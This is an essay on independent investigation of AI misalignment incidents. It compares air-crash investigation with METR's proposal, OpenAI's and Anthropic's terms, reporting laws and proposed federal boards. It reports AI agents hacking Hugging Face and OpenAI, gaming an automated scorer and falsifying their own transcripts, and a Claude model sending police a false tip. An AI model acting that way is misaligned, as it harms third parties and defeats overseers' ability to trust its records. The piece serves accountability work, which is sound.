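In April 2019 a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran through a T-junction near Key Largo, Florida. It hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. The driver, George McGee, had dropped a phone and was pressing the accelerator.

Within about three minutes of the crash, the car sent a file of data from its cameras and other systems to Tesla and deleted its own copy. Police and the victims' lawyers tried to obtain the data, but Tesla told the lawyers it did not have the file. The lawyers' experts then copied the memory of the car's Autopilot computer. As the Washington Post reported in 2025, a hacker known as greentheonly found evidence in that copy that the car had created and uploaded the file. Tesla then found the file on its own servers.

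Tesla's lawyers told the jury that the company had handled the data clumsily but had not meant to hide it. The plaintiffs used the data to argue that the car had detected the danger and failed to warn McGee. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict.

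The recovery shows why an investigator should test a claim that evidence no longer exists, though the verdict doesn't establish that Tesla deliberately concealed the file. Even after a file is gone, a computer may retain its name, its size or a record of its transfer. An investigator studying an AI agent could compare the transcripts a developer supplies with the developer's own billing records, backup lists and records of which runs it started.

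OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that it could not feasibly reconstruct the timestamps missing from the July transcripts, and they had no authority to examine the systems and check that claim.

### METR's proposal for AI incidents

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI announced its role in the attack on Hugging Face, METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. A propensity is a model's tendency to act in a certain way. According to The Decoder, METR wants developers to keep systematic records of misalignment incidents and to have independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the worst ones.

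Some of METR's questions are about the incident: which models took part, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. The rest are about training, such as whether it rewarded the behaviour and whether the developer's planned changes would fix the cause.

To answer the questions about training, METR wants investigators to be able to search the training data with AI classifiers, for example to count how often similar conduct occurred there. In a more demanding test, investigators would remove part of the data, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour changed. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and suggests shorter ones to establish basic facts quickly.

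The NTSB wants to know why an aircraft crashed and whether others have the same fault. METR goes further than most crash investigators because it also wants to know what a model might do in situations that have not yet occurred. That makes sense for a model that may run in thousands of other places, but the answers will usually be less certain than an account of one event.

### The terms OpenAI agreed to

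On 29 July OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and what were they for?
2. What instructions did the agents receive?
3. What were the key actions, and in what order?
4. How did the agents reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they actively conceal what they did?
6. Did they collaborate?
7. Did the ExploitGym test contribute to their behaviour?

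Questions 1 to 6 closely resemble questions in METR's proposal, and OpenAI asked for question 7. The agreement left out three other topics from the proposal: whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse, and how training had produced the behaviour.

Question 7 was fair. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. But asking about the test without asking about training could make the test seem more important than it was, because a different model might have reported the impossible tasks and stopped.

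OpenAI also chose the period to be examined, from 26 June, when it said an agent first gained administrator access to Artifactory, to 13 July, when it said the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place. That period is sensible for studying the attack, but it excluded the agents' message boards in May and their later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. In an air accident investigation, the airline can't limit which weeks of its maintenance records the NTSB examines.

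The investigators were originally due to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice. They could ask for datasets but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They took no fee but accepted free computing credits. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report except the general scope and terms of the work.

| | NTSB air accident investigation | OpenAI, July–August 2026 | Anthropic, agreed by September 2026 |
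|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Set by the NTSB | Seven agreed questions, with dates set by OpenAI | Four incidents, with access to transcripts from outside their dates |
| Access | Can subpoena records and witnesses | Data and interviews that OpenAI agreed to provide | Wide access, with staff free to share confidential information |
| Time | Often a year or more | Two days planned, six in the end | Eight weeks, with a possible extension |

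The terms with Anthropic cover its four cybersecurity incidents and are considerably better. Anthropic also wrote that it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary. It announced the agreement on 9 September, and METR's list of updates up to 5 November includes no report on the incidents. The work may have started later or continued beyond eight weeks, so the lack of a report does not suggest a problem.

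### Who decides what readers see?

Two other METR publications about Anthropic show how much publication rights can vary, although neither was an incident investigation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have redacted the review or stopped its publication, though Anthropic did neither.

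Anthropic could redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. METR shared its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other AI developers.

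A right to disclose redactions is valuable because readers learn that important evidence is missing, though they still can't check the reasoning that depended on it. The NTSB also protects trade secrets, but the agency rather than the manufacturer decides what goes into the docket.

### Is METR independent enough?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a building that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objects that METR has only about 35 employees, accepts free use of the companies' models, and has indirectly received money from a funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic.

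These objections differ in strength. A team of three learned a great deal about the July attack, so a small staff can investigate one incident, though it could not monitor a whole company. The credits from OpenAI alone are unlikely to decide whether METR survives, because they were worth about $400,000, and METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. The social ties are a stronger objection, because an investigator may go easier on friends without noticing.

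The company's power to end the arrangement may be the most important objection for incident investigation, though Gyges ranks it last. Even an impartial investigator has to consider whether a harsh report will mean less access next time. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge a related pressure but stand by their conclusions.

METR's main defence is its policy of refusing payment and disclosing the terms of its work. Its investigators also argue that OpenAI set a good precedent by bringing in outsiders early and sharing more data when asked. Their argument is a persuasive case for doing the investigation, since the public would otherwise know much less, but it does not address the objection that OpenAI could have refused.

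Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) argues instead in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the evidence itself should be public. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, so an outsider can't simply check a company's claims against a standard, as an auditor would. If other researchers could examine the evidence, they would not have to rely so heavily on METR's independence. But companies may still withhold the evidence that matters most, as METR's November assessment shows.

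In October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was starting to receive access similar to an employee's. It also said that evaluators should not hold shares in, or depend on, the company they evaluate. Anthropic is working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early discussions with several more, including Hugging Face. Having several evaluators reduces the risk that one group's friendships or mistakes will shape every conclusion, but Anthropic still chooses them all.

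### When must a company report an incident?

Outsiders can investigate an incident only if they know about it. Three laws require some AI companies to report certain incidents to a government.

| Law | What companies must report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | Usually 15 days, 10 after a death, 2 for the most widespread harm or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Little practical effect until the postponed high-risk rules start in December 2027 |
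| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" involving the most advanced models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents involving the most advanced models | 72 hours | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

Article 73 also protects evidence by requiring a company to inform the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later assessment of the cause. A separate duty in Article 55 covers serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models, and has applied since August 2025.

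It is unclear whether SB 53 would require a company to report an attack like the one in July. Most of its reporting categories require death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has come about. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The July agents were mainly trying to fool an automated scorer, so lawyers could argue either way. A company might need to reconstruct what the agents were trying to do before it knew whether it had to report the attack.

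The deadlines also do little about incidents a company has not noticed. Hoefer describes a Claude model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police during testing in July. Anthropic discovered the tip in late September and told the police in early October. A company could meet a 15-day deadline that starts on discovery and still inform the victim more than two months after the event.

The US government has begun to address incidents that cause no outside harm. In October 2026 three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. The guidance also covers near misses. The agencies ask developers to preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, reconstruct the agent's actions and find the root cause. The White House's AI task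 force went further and said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, but it was still designing the disclosure process.

### The case for an independent investigating body

When a company reports an incident to a government, the report still gives the company's own account. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, want a federal agency modelled on the NTSB to conduct its own investigations. According to a summary of their proposal in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, the agency could demand documents and testimony and bring in outside experts such as METR. To limit the burden on companies, it would investigate only after clearly defined events, stay within the scope of the incident and protect some confidential information.

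Senator Ed Markey introduced a similar plan in September 2026. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the plan would create a five-member board with the power to subpoena witnesses. The board would study near misses as well as successful attacks and would not assign legal fault. Its main reviews would cover AI-led hacks that affect federal computer systems or critical infrastructure. The attack on Hugging Face helped prompt the bill but might not qualify for one of these reviews, depending on how the board interpreted those terms.

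A bipartisan bill followed in November, according to *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Neither bill had become law by early December.

A new agency would have difficulty hiring staff who understand advanced models, because AI companies can pay them far more. It would also become a target for thieves if it held complete transcripts of successful attacks. Companies that now volunteer information might wait for a subpoena, although legal protection for early reports could reduce that risk.

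Despite these problems, the case for compulsory powers is strong. OpenAI's cooperation greatly improved the July investigation, but the investigators could only ask for the larger set of transcripts. A less willing company could have stopped after the first two days, leaving the public with conclusions based on fewer than 300 transcripts instead of about 1,300. Even compulsory disclosure can take a long time. In the Key Largo case, the court could order Tesla to produce evidence, but the jury did not see the recovered data until six years after the crash.

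The agency could adopt the NTSB's party system to get technical help. The developer's engineers would explain how the scaffold works and where it stores its logs, while the agency's investigators would choose the questions and write the analysis. In July, by contrast, OpenAI ran its own investigation, and the independent researchers took part at its invitation.

### Where the comparison breaks down

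US rules require newer airliners to record at least 88 kinds of measurement in a device built to survive a crash. No comparable rule specifies what an AI agent's transcript must contain, how precise its timestamps must be or who must keep a copy. Some of the July agents also found ways to falsify the output in their own transcripts, which an aircraft can't do with its flight data.

In most places, no safety investigator can compel a developer to hand over an agent's records. Police and courts have such powers, but they use them to decide whether someone broke the law or owes compensation. One incident can also involve evidence held by several companies in different countries. Annex 13 sets out which country leads an air accident investigation and who may take part, but no equivalent treaty exists for AI agents.

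The number of actors is another difficulty. A crash usually involves one or two aircraft and a few people making the immediate decisions. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and they did not all have the same motive. A single statement of probable cause could hide those differences, so investigators would do better to describe how the attack began, estimate how common each motive was, and examine the main organisers individually. The specialist groups would also need to divide the work differently, with some following joint projects across hundreds of transcripts.

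AI investigators have an advantage over the NTSB because they can rerun the agent they are investigating, which is impossible with the crew of a crashed aircraft. Reruns require the original model, so an investigating body would need the power to preserve models as well as logs, and a safe place to run the models.
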